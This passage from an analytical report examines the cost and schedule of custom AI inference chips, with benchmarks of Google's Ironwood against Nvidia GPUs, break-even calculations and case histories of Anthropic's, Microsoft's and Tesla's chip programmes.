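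Epoch AI's figures come closer to what a chip costs a company that designs its own, but they leave out the cost of the design. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* puts Nvidia's gross margin at 75%, so production costs are about a quarter of the price. If that margin applies to the GB200, pricing the chip at cost would raise its score from 1.76 to about 7, above the 5.88 of Google's v6e, which first went on sale within a few months of it. This suggests that, on paper, Google saved money by avoiding Nvidia's profit rather than by making a chip that cost less to produce for the same peak speed.

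### Ironwood on SemiAnalysis's benchmark

A better test appeared in September 2026, when Ibarra, Quilici and Shan published the first third-party inference results for Google's Ironwood in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. They used SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark to compare Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300, two Blackwell-generation GPUs. The chips ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open model from Alibaba, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. All three used 8-bit numbers and produced one token per pass, without speculative decoding.

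The table gives the cost per million tokens, counting both prompts and answers. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of what each chip costs a large AI company to buy and run. The top row is calculated from the published speeds and cost ratios.

| Service level | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second for each user | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
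| Half of all requests finished within 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

The saving over the B200 was about a third at the slowest speed, 18% at the middle one and 8% for the 20-second response. At response times of around 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper. A headline figure such as "up to 50% better performance per dollar" therefore applies only near the slowest speed, where users also waited longer for an answer to begin, 5.4 seconds on average against 3.75 on the B200.

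Ironwood beat the B200 by 5% at 20 tokens per second, processing 9,364 tokens per second against 8,903, but it was slower over most of the range. Its advantage is its lower hourly cost. SemiAnalysis puts Google's own cost at $1.03 per chip-hour, and the published ratios imply about $1.21 for an outside buyer of the TPU, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300.

The comparison with the B300 is the least informative, because the B300 was hardly faster than the B200 in this test. Its buyers presumably pay extra for 4-bit arithmetic, which the test did not use. Ironwood has no circuits for 4-bit numbers, and Ibarra and colleagues say that Nvidia's GPUs still lead when they run models in that format, which lowers quality somewhat. A company whose models work well with 4-bit numbers would give up that lead by choosing Ironwood.

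Nvidia also sells the 72-GPU GB300 rack, a stronger system than either of these GPUs. Its software can run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. Google does the same for Gemini, but in September its public software could not yet do it well. When the rack split the work this way, Ironwood was competitive with it at short and long response times. At medium response times, the rack did about 30% more work per dollar, even with the TPU priced at Google's internal cost.

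Google's engineers did most of the tuning and spent hundreds of hours on this one model. Vendors usually tune their own entries in such tests, but a customer with a different model would need similar work. Performance also depends on how well the model's shape fits the chip. Ironwood's arithmetic grids are 256 cells wide, but attention in a model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss works with lists of 64 numbers, so one step of it can use only a quarter of that width. A company that designs both the model and the chip can avoid such mismatches, so tests on open models may understate what a custom chip saves its owner.

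### The chips that nobody outside has tested

MLPerf, the industry's best-known benchmark, is of little help in comparing custom chips with Nvidia's, because vendors choose whether to enter their chips. Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that the April 2026 inference round covered only accelerators from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, so it included no custom chips from Amazon, Meta or OpenAI. The Decoder also noted that Google's Ironwood and Cerebras's chips were missing. Google had last entered a TPU, the v6e, a year earlier.

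MLPerf measures speed, not cost, but its results still show how quickly Nvidia's systems are improving. In the September 2026 round, Nvidia's Rubin racks had up to 3.7 times the throughput of its GB300 racks, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. For training, NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that Nvidia had the shortest time on all seven tests and that no other company's platform entered every one.

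Newer benchmarks simulate the work of AI agents. When SemiAnalysis launched AgentX in August, it listed only Nvidia and AMD chips. By November it had a result for Trainium3, which did more work per dollar than the GB300. Artificial Analysis has replaced its simple fixed-speed test with AA-AgentPerf, which replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve before it becomes too slow. The test has three service levels for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 20 tokens per second with a wait of up to 10 seconds to 180 tokens per second with a wait of up to 3 seconds.

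AA-AgentPerf's dollar figures will still be more useful to a chip's renter than to its owner. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* divides throughput by the hourly rental price, or by Artificial Analysis' own estimate where no market price exists. For a chip its owner doesn't rent out, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño, any rental price would be hypothetical. The power figures should be more useful, because Artificial Analysis measures the power each accelerator draws during the test instead of relying on its rated power.

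The largest gap in the evidence is on the cost of Meta's MTIA chips. Epoch AI leaves them out of its price data, along with Microsoft's Maia, and the public evidence on their cost comes from Meta. The evidence on Jalapeño is slightly better because SemiAnalysis's staff watched OpenAI run the tests.

### How many chips repay a design

A company saves money only if the savings on all its chips exceed the cost of designing them. Let F be the fixed cost of the design. Let s be the saving per chip, which is the lifetime cost of doing that chip's work on a rival's hardware minus the lifetime cost of the custom chip itself. The programme breaks even at this number of chips:

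N = F ÷ s

The usual figure for F is half a billion dollars, which comes from unnamed industry sources in an April 2026 Reuters report that NDTV republished. The sources attributed the cost to employing skilled engineers and ensuring that manufacturing produces no defects, but did not say whether it covers software or a second attempt. The figure is a rough one for the industry, not an estimate of Anthropic's budget.

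If F is $500 million and the chips number 200,000, as an unconfirmed report in October said, each chip would have to save $2,500 to cover its share of the design cost. SemiAnalysis's hourly costs offer a rough check on whether that is realistic. Suppose a chip runs around the clock for four years, or about 35,000 hours. At 100 tokens per second per user, an hour of Ironwood costs an outside buyer $1.21, and the same work on a B200 costs about $1.48. Ironwood therefore saves about 27 cents an hour, or roughly $9,600 over four years. At 20 tokens per second, the saving is about $21,400. But where the GB300 rack did 30% more work per dollar, each Ironwood would lose about $8,300, and making more chips would not recover the design cost.

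Anthropic's choice is different because it already buys TPUs. A chip of its own that matched Ironwood would save it only the difference between what outside buyers pay for Ironwood and what the chip costs Google, which is about 18 cents an hour, or $6,300 over four years. That is still well above $2,500, but it assumes that Anthropic could have its chip made as cheaply as Google can, on a first attempt and at a far lower volume.

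The fixed cost is also likely to exceed $500 million. Anthropic would need programmers for the compiler and kernels, and a hundred of them would cost $400 million over four years, assuming $1 million a year each including shares and overheads. If the first version of the chip needs a small correction, new masks, test wafers and several months of engineering might add $100 million. If the architects misjudged the workload, the company might have to pay for the whole design again.

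| What F includes | F | Saving needed per chip, for 200,000 chips | Chips needed, at $6,300 saved per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design only | $500 million | $2,500 | 79,000 |
| Design and software staff | $900 million | $4,500 | 143,000 |
| The same, with a small correction | $1 billion | $5,000 | 159,000 |
| The same staff, with a complete second design | $1.4 billion | $7,000 | 222,000 |

The figure in the last row exceeds the rumoured production run, so at that saving Anthropic would lose money on the project. In the other rows it would save more than it spent. Interest makes the result slightly worse in every row, because Anthropic pays for the design years before the chips save anything. At 9% a year, the rate on the notes that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom, $500 million spent three years early has to save about $650 million to break even.

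The number of chips needed to recover the design cost, F, depends more on the saving per chip, s, than on F itself. Doubling F doubles that number, but a modest change in the price or speed of either chip can reduce s to zero. For example, an Ironwood at $1.21 an hour costs about $42,400 over four years. If Anthropic's own chip cost the same to run as Google's but did 15% less work, it would lose its $6,300 advantage.

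### What a late chip loses

A rival's chips also get better while a custom chip is in development. Suppose that Anthropic plans a chip with 1.4 times a rival's performance per dollar on the intended launch date, and that the rival improves 1.4 times a year. If the launch slips by t years, the remaining advantage is:

1.4 ÷ 1.4^t

A one-year delay reduces the chip's advantage to a factor of exactly 1, so the chip saves nothing. Even a six-month delay reduces the advantage to about 1.18 and cuts the saving on a given amount of work from 29% to 15%.

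The assumed rate of 1.4 is slightly low according to Epoch AI's data. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year. That average includes the effect of buyers switching to cheaper chips, so it doesn't measure any one company's progress. But Nvidia's chips improved at the same rate over a longer period. The GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which works out to 49% a year over nine years.

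| Rival's improvement per year | Where the figure comes from | Delay that removes a 1.4-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | Epoch AI's data, 2023 to mid-2024 | almost 6 years |
| 36% | Low end of Epoch AI's range for 2023–2025 | 13 months |
| 49% | Epoch AI's average for 2023–2025 | 10 months |
| 66% | High end of the range | 8 months |
| about 100% | Epoch AI's data, mid-2024 to the end of 2025 | 6 months |

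The top and bottom rows describe consecutive periods, which shows how uneven the progress is. Performance per dollar hardly changed while customers were buying H100s and then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell replaced them. A delay of several months between two Nvidia generations may therefore cost little, while a delay of a few weeks that takes the launch past a new generation can be ruinous. If a Rubin rack has 3.7 times the throughput of a GB300 rack and costs twice as much, it does 1.85 times the work per dollar. A custom chip that was meant to beat the GB300 by 1.4 times would then be about 24% worse than Rubin. (The figure of 3.7 is Nvidia's best case, and the doubled price is only an assumption.)

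Peak speeds also don't reflect improvements in software. NVIDIA (2026) reports that GB300 racks produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens on DeepSeek-R1 as they had six months earlier on the same hardware, which cuts the cost of each token by up to 63%. Similarly, SemiAnalysis's *Agentic inference costs* shows that running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a B300 became 56% cheaper than in a result from 2 October. These are also best cases, and a new chip's software usually has plenty of room for improvement too. But Nvidia's gains come partly from other people's work (the cloud company Nebius, an Nvidia customer, achieved the 2.7-fold speed-up), whereas the only user of a custom chip has to find and pay for every improvement itself.

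Even a custom chip that launches on time is worth ordering for only a limited period. At an improvement rate of 49% a year, its 1.4-fold advantage over the newest rival lasts about ten months from launch, unless its price falls or its software improves faster. Within that time, the company has to buy most of the chips it needs to break even or have the next version ready. Chips already installed can remain useful for years, because the company has already paid for them and they only have to bring in more than their power and upkeep cost.

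### How much of Anthropic's computing an inference chip could do

A chip can save money only on the work it can do. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing reports that less than a third of this, by the filing's estimate, went to serving Claude's customers, and that most went to research and development. Serving customers therefore cost less than about $3 billion in those six months.

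If a custom chip did a quarter of that work with 1.4 times the performance per dollar, it would save up to $213 million in six months and recover a $500 million design cost in about 14 months. Anthropic's spending has grown quickly since then, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the share spent on serving customers stayed the same, the same chip would recover its design cost in about half a year. Both calculations assume 1.4 times the performance per dollar of whatever Anthropic would otherwise use, which for much of its work is a TPU or a Trainium, not an Nvidia GPU.

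The share spent on serving customers may have fallen. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference, which puts inference at about 40% of the combined total. That estimate relies on press reports of Anthropic's projections and gross margin, so part of the difference could come from the method used. In both years, most of the spending went to work that a chip limited to serving customers could not have done.

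But "research" and "training" do not always mean the kind of computing that needs a training chip. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason and write code, has a loop with two very different halves:

1. A group of chips runs the current model and produces many attempts at each task.
2. A program or another model scores the attempts.
3. A second group of chips uses the scores to adjust the weights.
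4. The training chips send the new weights to the generating chips, and the loop repeats.

An inference chip could produce the attempts, or rollouts, that Anthropic already runs on Trainium. It could also run evaluations, generate synthetic training data, or run Claude for Anthropic's staff.

The share of Anthropic's research computing that goes to generation of this kind is not public. If serving customers takes a third of the computing bill and generation takes a quarter of the rest, an inference chip could in principle do half of all the work. If generation takes half of the rest, the chip could do two thirds.

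Generation for research is also easier in some respects, because nobody is waiting for the answers. The chip can run very large batches at low speed, where Ironwood had its greatest cost advantage over the B200. A chip designed for quick replies would be less suitable, because its owner would have paid for unneeded speed. Research would also keep the chips busy at night, when customers use them less, which matters because the break-even calculation assumes round-the-clock use.

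AI developers cannot always switch chips between serving customers and research today. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers may not control the chips on which cloud partners such as Amazon and Google serve their models, and so may be unable to use those chips for research. Anthropic could do so with its own chips in its own data centres.

Technical obstacles remain. The generating chips repeatedly need updated weights, and for a model with a trillion one-byte weights, each update sends a terabyte to every copy. Rounding may also cause the training chips to calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text than the generating chips did. Engineers can correct for this, but a large enough mismatch makes training unstable. An inference chip also would not help with step 3 or with the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from existing text.

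Like other writers, Martindale (2026) assumes in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* that Anthropic's chip will be for inference. The way the bill is split gives Anthropic a reason to want a chip that can also generate text cheaply in bulk, even if customers would prefer one with the shortest response time.

### Bargaining power

A custom chip might save a company money on chips that other companies make, since a customer with an alternative can ask for a lower price. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis made this argument about TPUs in November 2025, writing in the subtitle of *TPUv7* that the more TPUs AI companies buy, the more they save on GPUs. By Longport's account of their analysis, OpenAI had obtained a 30% discount just by threatening to buy TPUs.

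The mechanism is plausible because Nvidia has room to cut its prices. Suppose that a GPU sells for $100 and costs $25 to make. A custom chip with 1.4 times the performance per dollar loses its advantage if the GPU's price falls to about $71, and Nvidia would still keep a margin of 65%. The customer saves 29% whether it uses the custom chip or buys the cheaper GPU. If it buys the GPU, the custom chip pays for itself without being used, but a company that judged the chip only by the tokens it produced would miss those savings.

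Anthropic now spends almost $40 billion a year on computing, so a 1.25% discount would recover the cost of a $500 million chip design in one year. The chance of such a discount may be the strongest financial argument for a small chip team, since 15 people cost Anthropic very little compared with the amount at stake in each negotiation.

The evidence for this is thin, however, because neither OpenAI nor Nvidia publishes their contract prices, so outsiders can't check the 30%. If OpenAI did get a discount, it was by pointing to a working chip that Google was ready to supply. Anthropic's own chip has no specification or date, so a supplier negotiating 2027 deliveries could safely ignore it.

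Anthropic has less bargaining power to gain from its own chip than OpenAI had, because it can already make its four chip suppliers compete for its orders. It also relies on some of its suppliers to help it borrow. According to Epoch AI, Google and Broadcom both take on part of the risk for the investors who finance Anthropic's TPUs. Anthropic cannot easily threaten to leave suppliers whose backing it needs. If Broadcom is also the design partner for Anthropic's chip, the chip would give Anthropic leverage over Google or Nvidia but not over Broadcom.

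In-house chip engineers can help Anthropic negotiate even if it has no chip of its own. They know what a wafer, a stack of HBM and a package should cost, so they can tell whether a supplier's quote is reasonable. They can also judge suppliers' promises about future chips, which matters because Anthropic has to commit billions of dollars to those chips years ahead.

### Relief from the shortage

Reuters attributed Anthropic's interest in chips to shortage, which also raises the price of compute. Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. Anthropic blamed the fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. If that capacity cost 20% more than it would have under a long contract, Anthropic paid a premium of about $830 million in three months, more than the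 estimated cost of designing a chip.

A custom chip could prevent such costs only if it increased the number of accelerators Anthropic can get, but it mostly competes with other accelerators for the same wafers, packaging and HBM. If memory makers are already selling all the HBM they can produce, the 288 GB used in an Anthropic chip can't go into a Rubin or a TPU 8i. The world's supply of accelerators stays about the same, and Anthropic gains only if the memory would otherwise have gone into chips for another company's use.

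Anthropic might even be at a disadvantage in getting parts, because a supplier with little to spare has good reason to favour customers who order millions and pay in advance. A first run of 200,000 chips is small compared with the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs that existed at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count, and those made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Established programmes can also grow much faster than a new one. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. For more capacity in the next year or two, Anthropic would do better to order more TPUs.

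A custom chip can still ease the shortage by drawing on capacity that other AI companies are not using, perhaps at Samsung, or by producing more from each scarce part. If Anthropic's chip and model together needed half as much memory for each conversation's cache, the same HBM could serve up to twice as many conversations wherever memory is the limit. Anthropic could make some of that saving on the chips it already rents by changing only the model. Leaving out HBM, as Groq did and as Amazon does in its new decode chip, would avoid the memory shortage but use many more leading-edge wafers.

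## How long a custom chip takes

Google designed, built and installed its first TPU in 15 months. Amazon bought its chip designers in 2015, and ten years passed before nearly half a million of their accelerators were being used for Claude. Google's figure covers one chip from design to installation, while Amazon's runs from acquiring a design team to large-scale use. A company that plans on 15 months will probably be late.

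### Three measures of time

Engineers usually count from the start of design to the first deployment, when the chip begins to do real work in a data centre. Anyone paying for the chip would rather count from the formation of the team, because a new programme spends months hiring its designers. To measure how long the chips take to matter, the count has to continue until the company's own chips do a large share of its frontier-model work, meaning the training and running of its most advanced models.

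| Company | Start of design to first deployment | Team formed to first deployment | Team formed to a large share of frontier-model work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 months (TPU v1) | 15 months to 2 years (2013 to 2015) | 4 to 9 years (between 2017 and 2022) |
| Amazon | Not public | 4 to 5 years (2015 to Inferentia, December 2019) | About 10 years (Project Rainier, October 2025) |
| Meta | About 2 years (the company's general figure) | About 4 years (2020 to MTIA 2i, 2024) | Not reached after 6 years |
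| OpenAI | About 22 months, if it deploys by the end of 2026 | About 2½ years, on the same condition | About 3½ years at the earliest (late 2027) |

The last column is the least precise because companies rarely publish the share. Google's TPUs could train models from 2017 and did more than 90% of the company's training by 2022, so they passed any reasonable threshold between those years. Amazon's entry depends on Claude, a customer's model, and nobody outside Amazon and Anthropic knows how much of Claude's work runs on Trainium. Amazon's count from 2015 also includes the years its team spent on chips for ordinary computing.

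The scale of a "first deployment" also varies. OpenAI plans to install only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026. Meta reached a similar point within about two years, with a small test deployment of MTIA 1, but then cancelled the large rollout. The four years in Meta's row run to its first chip in large-scale production, so OpenAI's 2½ years don't prove that it was faster than Meta.

### Where the months go

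Chip designers seldom publish a schedule for each stage, but OpenAI has disclosed enough dates to reconstruct most of one chip's schedule. Tesla's AI5, a chip for robots and AI training, is a second example of the later stages. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw Computing Power* puts its final tape-out in April 2026 and the planned start of volume production in April 2027. The ranges in the last column are estimates that fit dates like these, not survey results.

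| Stage | Dates from actual programmes | Plausible range for a first accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and architecture | OpenAI: about 7 months before "initial design" | 6–12 months |
| Logic design and verification | OpenAI: 9 months to tape-out, including physical design | 9–15 months, including physical design |
| Physical design | Tesla: about 3 more months for a second foundry's version | 4–8 months, mostly in parallel with the logic design |
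| Manufacture | OpenAI: about 6 months, including packaging | 3–5 months |
| Packaging | Included in OpenAI's 6 months | 1–2 months |
| Bring-up and qualification | Meta's Iris: 6 weeks of early tests; OpenAI: about 7 months from first chips to planned deployment | 3–9 months |
| Ramp to high volume | OpenAI: about 12 months from first deployment to most of its 2027 output | 6–18 months |

Verification takes roughly half of a project's time, according to Siemens EDA. Much of it happens while other engineers are still writing the logic, so adding up the time for each stage would overstate the total. Extra engineers can shorten verification, up to a point.

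Chip designers can do very little to shorten manufacturing. A leading-edge chip has dozens of patterned layers, and the foundry has to finish each one before it starts the next. For every corrected version of the chip, the foundry has to repeat at least some of those layers.

Bring-up is the least predictable stage. Microsoft says in *Maia 200*, the announcement of its second accelerator, that AI models were running on the chip within days of the first packaged part's arrival. It also says that getting from first silicon to the first data-centre rack took less than half as long as in comparable programmes, but it doesn't give the number of months or name the programmes. Running a model is an early milestone, though, and Meta was still dealing with faults in MTIA 2i after the chip entered production.

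Published tape-out dates can also mislead. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in April 2026 that the company had taped out AI5. But Nam (2026), in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, points out that Musk posted a picture of a prototype marked with a code for the 13th week of the year, in late March. Since a foundry needs months to make a chip, Tesla had apparently taped out an earlier version well before April. When a chip is taped out more than once, the 12 months to volume production start from the last tape-out.

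### How many projects run late

The best-known figures on delays come from a survey that Siemens EDA runs every two years with Wilson Research Group. In the 2024 survey, 75% of projects were behind schedule, up from about two-thirds historically, its author, Harry Foster, told Semiconductor Engineering. Most participants' projects were also behind schedule in 2026, but the published summary doesn't give the exact share. Siemens EDA says that only 5% of chip respondents in 2026 succeeded with their first version, and that the overwhelming majority went through several before production.

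Of the 604 people surveyed, 320 work on chips for manufacture. The other 284 work on FPGAs, chips that engineers can reprogram after manufacture. FPGA projects have no comparable tape-out, but the finding that most projects are late includes them. The 5% corresponds to about 16 people if all the chip respondents answered.

A change in how participants were recruited in 2024 limits comparisons with earlier years. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, participants until 2022 came from industry lists, which included members of Siemens EDA's training site, whereas a sample provider now screens them for relevant experience. The fall from 14.4% in 2024 to 5% is more reliable because both figures come from the newer method, though some questions in 2024 had unusually many missing answers. In 2026, most questions had between 0% and 5% of answers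 missing.

The survey also has little information on how serious the problems were. A second version can be a fix for a serious fault or a planned improvement, as OpenAI's B0 version of Jalapeño seems to be, and a project that is two weeks late counts as late. Given the 5% figure, a schedule with no time for a second version assumes an unusual outcome, but the other 95% of first chips were not necessarily useless.

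Companies such as Anthropic may do worse than the average. Foster, of Siemens EDA, wrote in 2025 that the decline was especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design them, including large cloud companies, but he gave no separate figure for them. He argued that established chipmakers know from experience which rare cases can make a project fail, while software companies are used to releasing a product quickly and patching it later. His employer sells verification tools to such companies, but the histories of Meta and Microsoft fit his description.

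### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft developed its first accelerator, Maia 100, in 2019 and announced it in late 2023. In mid-2025 the chip was reportedly still only in internal tests and was not running ChatGPT or Copilot. The Decoder's *Microsoft’s Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia’s Blackwell* explains that Microsoft had designed it for image processing, before generative AI took off.

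Microsoft planned three successors, code-named Braga, Braga-R and Clea, for 2025, 2026 and 2027. In June 2025 The Information reported that Braga's mass production had slipped by at least six months, into 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025) attributes the account to three people involved and says they expected the chip to perform well below Nvidia's Blackwell.

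The delay had both technical and managerial causes. OpenAI, whose models Microsoft serves, asked for new features late in development. Microsoft added them, and the design became unstable in simulation. Managers still kept the original date for freezing the design. The pressure drove people to leave, and some teams lost up to a fifth of their members, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft custom AI chip hits delays*. Microsoft also scrapped plans for a separate training chip in early 2024.

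Braga became Maia 200, which was late but still useful. Microsoft says the chip does 30% more work per dollar than the newest hardware already in its fleet. By October 2026 it was running Microsoft's own models and some of OpenAI's, according to Reuters' *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026). That was about seven years after Microsoft started developing Maia 100.

Microsoft now plans to install its next chip, Maia 300, in 2027, potentially more than a million of them. A rack of 96 draws about 167 kilowatts, or 1.74 kilowatts per chip, so a million would need about 1.7 GW. This is roughly consistent with the "multi-gigawatt deployments" the company describes. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Maia is to become the main inference system for Microsoft's own products, and that practitioners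 have questioned Microsoft's claim about tokens per watt. Microsoft has not named the GPU systems it used for comparison.

2027 was the original date for Maia 300, once code-named Clea, so Braga's delay doesn't seem to have pushed it back. But Reuters counts Maia 300 as the third generation, which leaves out Braga-R, the chip planned between the two, so Microsoft may have kept the date by dropping Braga-R.

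### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla stopped its Dojo programme for a different reason. Dojo was a supercomputer built around Tesla's own D1 chip and used for training the networks behind the company's self-driving software. Tesla North's *Tesla Reboots Dojo After Musk’s ‘Hardcore’ AI Breakthrough* (2026) dates Dojo's unveiling to 2019. The first Dojo ran on a mix of D1 chips and Nvidia GPUs, and Tesla planned a second with a newer chip.

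Tesla disbanded the team in August 2025. Only weeks before, Musk had said he expected the second cluster to operate at scale in 2026, according to BusinessGhana's *Elon Musk confirms shutdown of Tesla Dojo an evolutionary dead end*. Musk explained the decision by saying that all paths had "converged to AI6", a chip Tesla was already developing for its robots and data centres, which made the second Dojo "an evolutionary dead end". He argued that developing two chip architectures side by side made no sense, according to The Decoder's *Tesla has shut down its Dojo supercomputer project*. Tesla meanwhile turned to Nvidia and AMD for most of its computing power.

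Musk revived the project in January 2026, once the AI5 design was in good shape and engineers were free for other work. TechSpot's *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown, pivots to "space-based AI compute"* reports that the new version, Dojo3, is meant for computing in orbit. In November Tesla changed the design of its training chip again, replacing the earlier reliance on fast on-chip memory with an assembly of several dies and stacked HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap*. Tesla is in effect starting its training chip over more than seven years after the unveiling.

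Tesla stopped Dojo even though the team had made a working chip. A company with good alternatives can decide at any point that its engineers would be more useful elsewhere. Anthropic also has alternatives, with four suppliers of accelerators, and as of July it could reportedly still abandon its own chip.

### Why surviving programmes look fast

A table of first deployments leaves out chips that haven't been deployed. Suppose five companies start designing chips on the same day. Two deploy after two years, one deploys after four, one is still trying after six, and one has given up. The three finished chips took an average of two years and eight months, but only two of the five companies would have a chip by then.

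The real table has the same bias. The median time from forming a team to first deployment is about 3¼ years for its four companies. Adding Microsoft, at seven years, raises the median to four. Meta's Olympus, Microsoft's training chip and the second Dojo are left out because they have no deployment date. All three were for training, so inference chips also have a better record than training chips.

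The history of a successful programme can also leave out failed attempts. A history of MTIA 2i that begins with its own design would omit MTIA 1, which Meta paid for and learned from. Dojo would count as a success in a table like this one because its D1 chip reached a data centre. OpenAI's entry is still only a plan.

### A range for Anthropic

Anthropic's programme started around July 2026. By then it had hired Clive Chan and begun early work. The table shows three projections from that month. None assumes a further speed-up from AI design tools, although OpenAI's pace already reflects some use of these tools.

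| Step | Fast case | Typical case | One failed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and architecture | 7 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Logic design, verification and physical design | 9 months | 13 months | 13 months |
| Manufacture and packaging of the first chips | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Bring-up and qualification | 7 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Correcting the chip | None | 4 months | 15 months |
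| Total | 29 months | 40 months | 51 months |
| First deployment | December 2028 | November 2029 | October 2030 |

In the fast case, the project matches OpenAI's schedule, including a tape-out time that OpenAI believes is a record, and the first version of the chip is good enough to deploy.

In the typical case, the engineers find a fault they can repair by changing only the upper layers of wiring. Foundries often hold back some partly finished wafers for this purpose, so the repair can skip much of the manufacturing. The diagnosis, the new masks and the remaining layers take four months in all. This brings the total to 40 months, which is close to the median for the four companies in the earlier table.

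The extra 15 months in the failed version consist of three to establish that the chip can't do its job, six to correct and verify the design, and six to manufacture it again. The team then goes through a full bring-up. If the architects had misjudged the workload, as Microsoft's did with Maia 100, they would have to return to the specification, and the delay would be longer.

First deployment in the second half of 2029 is the most reasonable expectation. The fast case requires record speed and a first chip that works. Only 5% to 30% of survey respondents, depending on the year, have reported a working first chip. The cases are 11 months apart, about as long as a chip's price advantage can last against an improving rival.

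If the October rumour is true and Anthropic had settled the specification by then, hiring and architecture took about three months instead of seven. If the remaining work goes at OpenAI's pace, the first deployment would come in August 2028.

### What could shorten or lengthen it

Experienced hires save time mainly at the beginning. Amir Salek and Chan have both seen an accelerator go from an idea to a chip, so they know which decisions have to come early and which suppliers to call. They may also prevent the worst delays, such as Microsoft's on Braga, when it accepted new features late and kept the old deadline. Anthropic wants a programme manager who knows "what a realistic silicon schedule looks like". In a case like Braga, that person would ideally refuse either the late features or the old deadline.

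A design partner helps most in the middle of the schedule. Broadcom, for example, already has physical-design engineers and tested connection blocks, whereas Anthropic would need a year or more to hire and train an equivalent group of engineers. If a partner cut design from 13 months to ten in the typical case, the first deployment would move up from November 2029 to August 2029.

Anthropic's chip could take longer because its team is smaller. OpenAI reportedly had 40 people two months before tape-out. Forty people can do at most 360 person-months of work in nine months, which would take Anthropic's 15 people 24 months. This comparison overstates Anthropic's disadvantage, because OpenAI's team was probably smaller at first and Anthropic's is growing. But if Anthropic's team keeps growing at the rate of its first four months, it won't reach 40 people until about June 2027. Until then, Anthropic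 has to give the partner more of the work or accept a later tape-out.

More partners also mean more boundaries where mistakes can go unnoticed, because separate teams may leave their assumptions unstated until bring-up exposes them, as Siemens EDA notes. Anthropic will have only a small staff to catch conflicting assumptions between its suppliers.

Using an unfamiliar foundry could add several months. Tesla is having both TSMC and Samsung make AI5, in slightly different versions because, as Musk put it, the two "translate designs to physical form differently". The Samsung version reached tape-out in July 2026, months after TSMC's (Shilov, 2026, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*). Anthropic would not have to convert an existing chip, but Broadcom's blocks for Jalapeño suit TSMC's process. A Samsung chip would need versions of them laid out for Samsung's process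 and tested again in silicon. Three extra months would move the typical case to February 2030.

Low yields could slow the increase in production even if the first chips work. Nam cites a market assumption, which Samsung has not confirmed, that more than 60% of the dies from Samsung's 2-nanometre process work. If defects fall at random, a die with twice the area of one that yields 60% would yield 36% (0.6 × 0.6). Accelerator dies tend to be large, so Anthropic could need many more wafers than a designer of smaller chips to get the same number of working dies.

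Anthropic's chip would take longer than these dates suggest to handle a large share of Claude's work. In the fast case, it might do so in late 2029, a year after deployment, if the first chip were good enough to order in volume. Google and Amazon both needed later generations. If Anthropic also needed a second generation, and it took two years, the chip would reach that share in late 2031 in the typical case and late 2032 in the case with a failed version.

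Making enough chips would be an obstacle in itself. Anthropic would need about 1.9 million chips like the rumoured one, allowing for supporting equipment, to match a quarter of the 15 GW of TPU capacity that Broadcom expects to supply over 2027 and 2028, and the rumoured first run is 200,000.

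## Whether AI tools shorten chip design

Anthropic can manage with a small chip team only if its design partners or Claude do much of the work. Anthropic's 15 people could need up to two years for the work that OpenAI's team did in nine months, according to the estimate in the previous section, or up to one year if Claude doubled each engineer's output. AI tools have already improved individual circuits and made it much faster to program new chips. The evidence that they shorten a whole chip project is weaker, because most of it is estimates by companies that sell AI models.

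### What Anthropic told investors

In November 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic was promoting Claude's chip-design skills to investors before its stock-market listing. According to a Chinese account of the story, 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前推介Claude芯片设计能力 称可缩短定制芯片研发周期* (2026), Anthropic presented AI-assisted engineering as a competitive advantage and said Claude could shorten development compared with the traditional workflows at Nvidia and AMD. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's engineers were comparing their work with estimates of how Nvidia and AMD operate, and had no measured times from equivalent projects. 钛媒体's *Anthropic据报利用Claude模型辅助自研芯片设计* describes the comparison the same way. None of the three outlets says how much time Claude could save.

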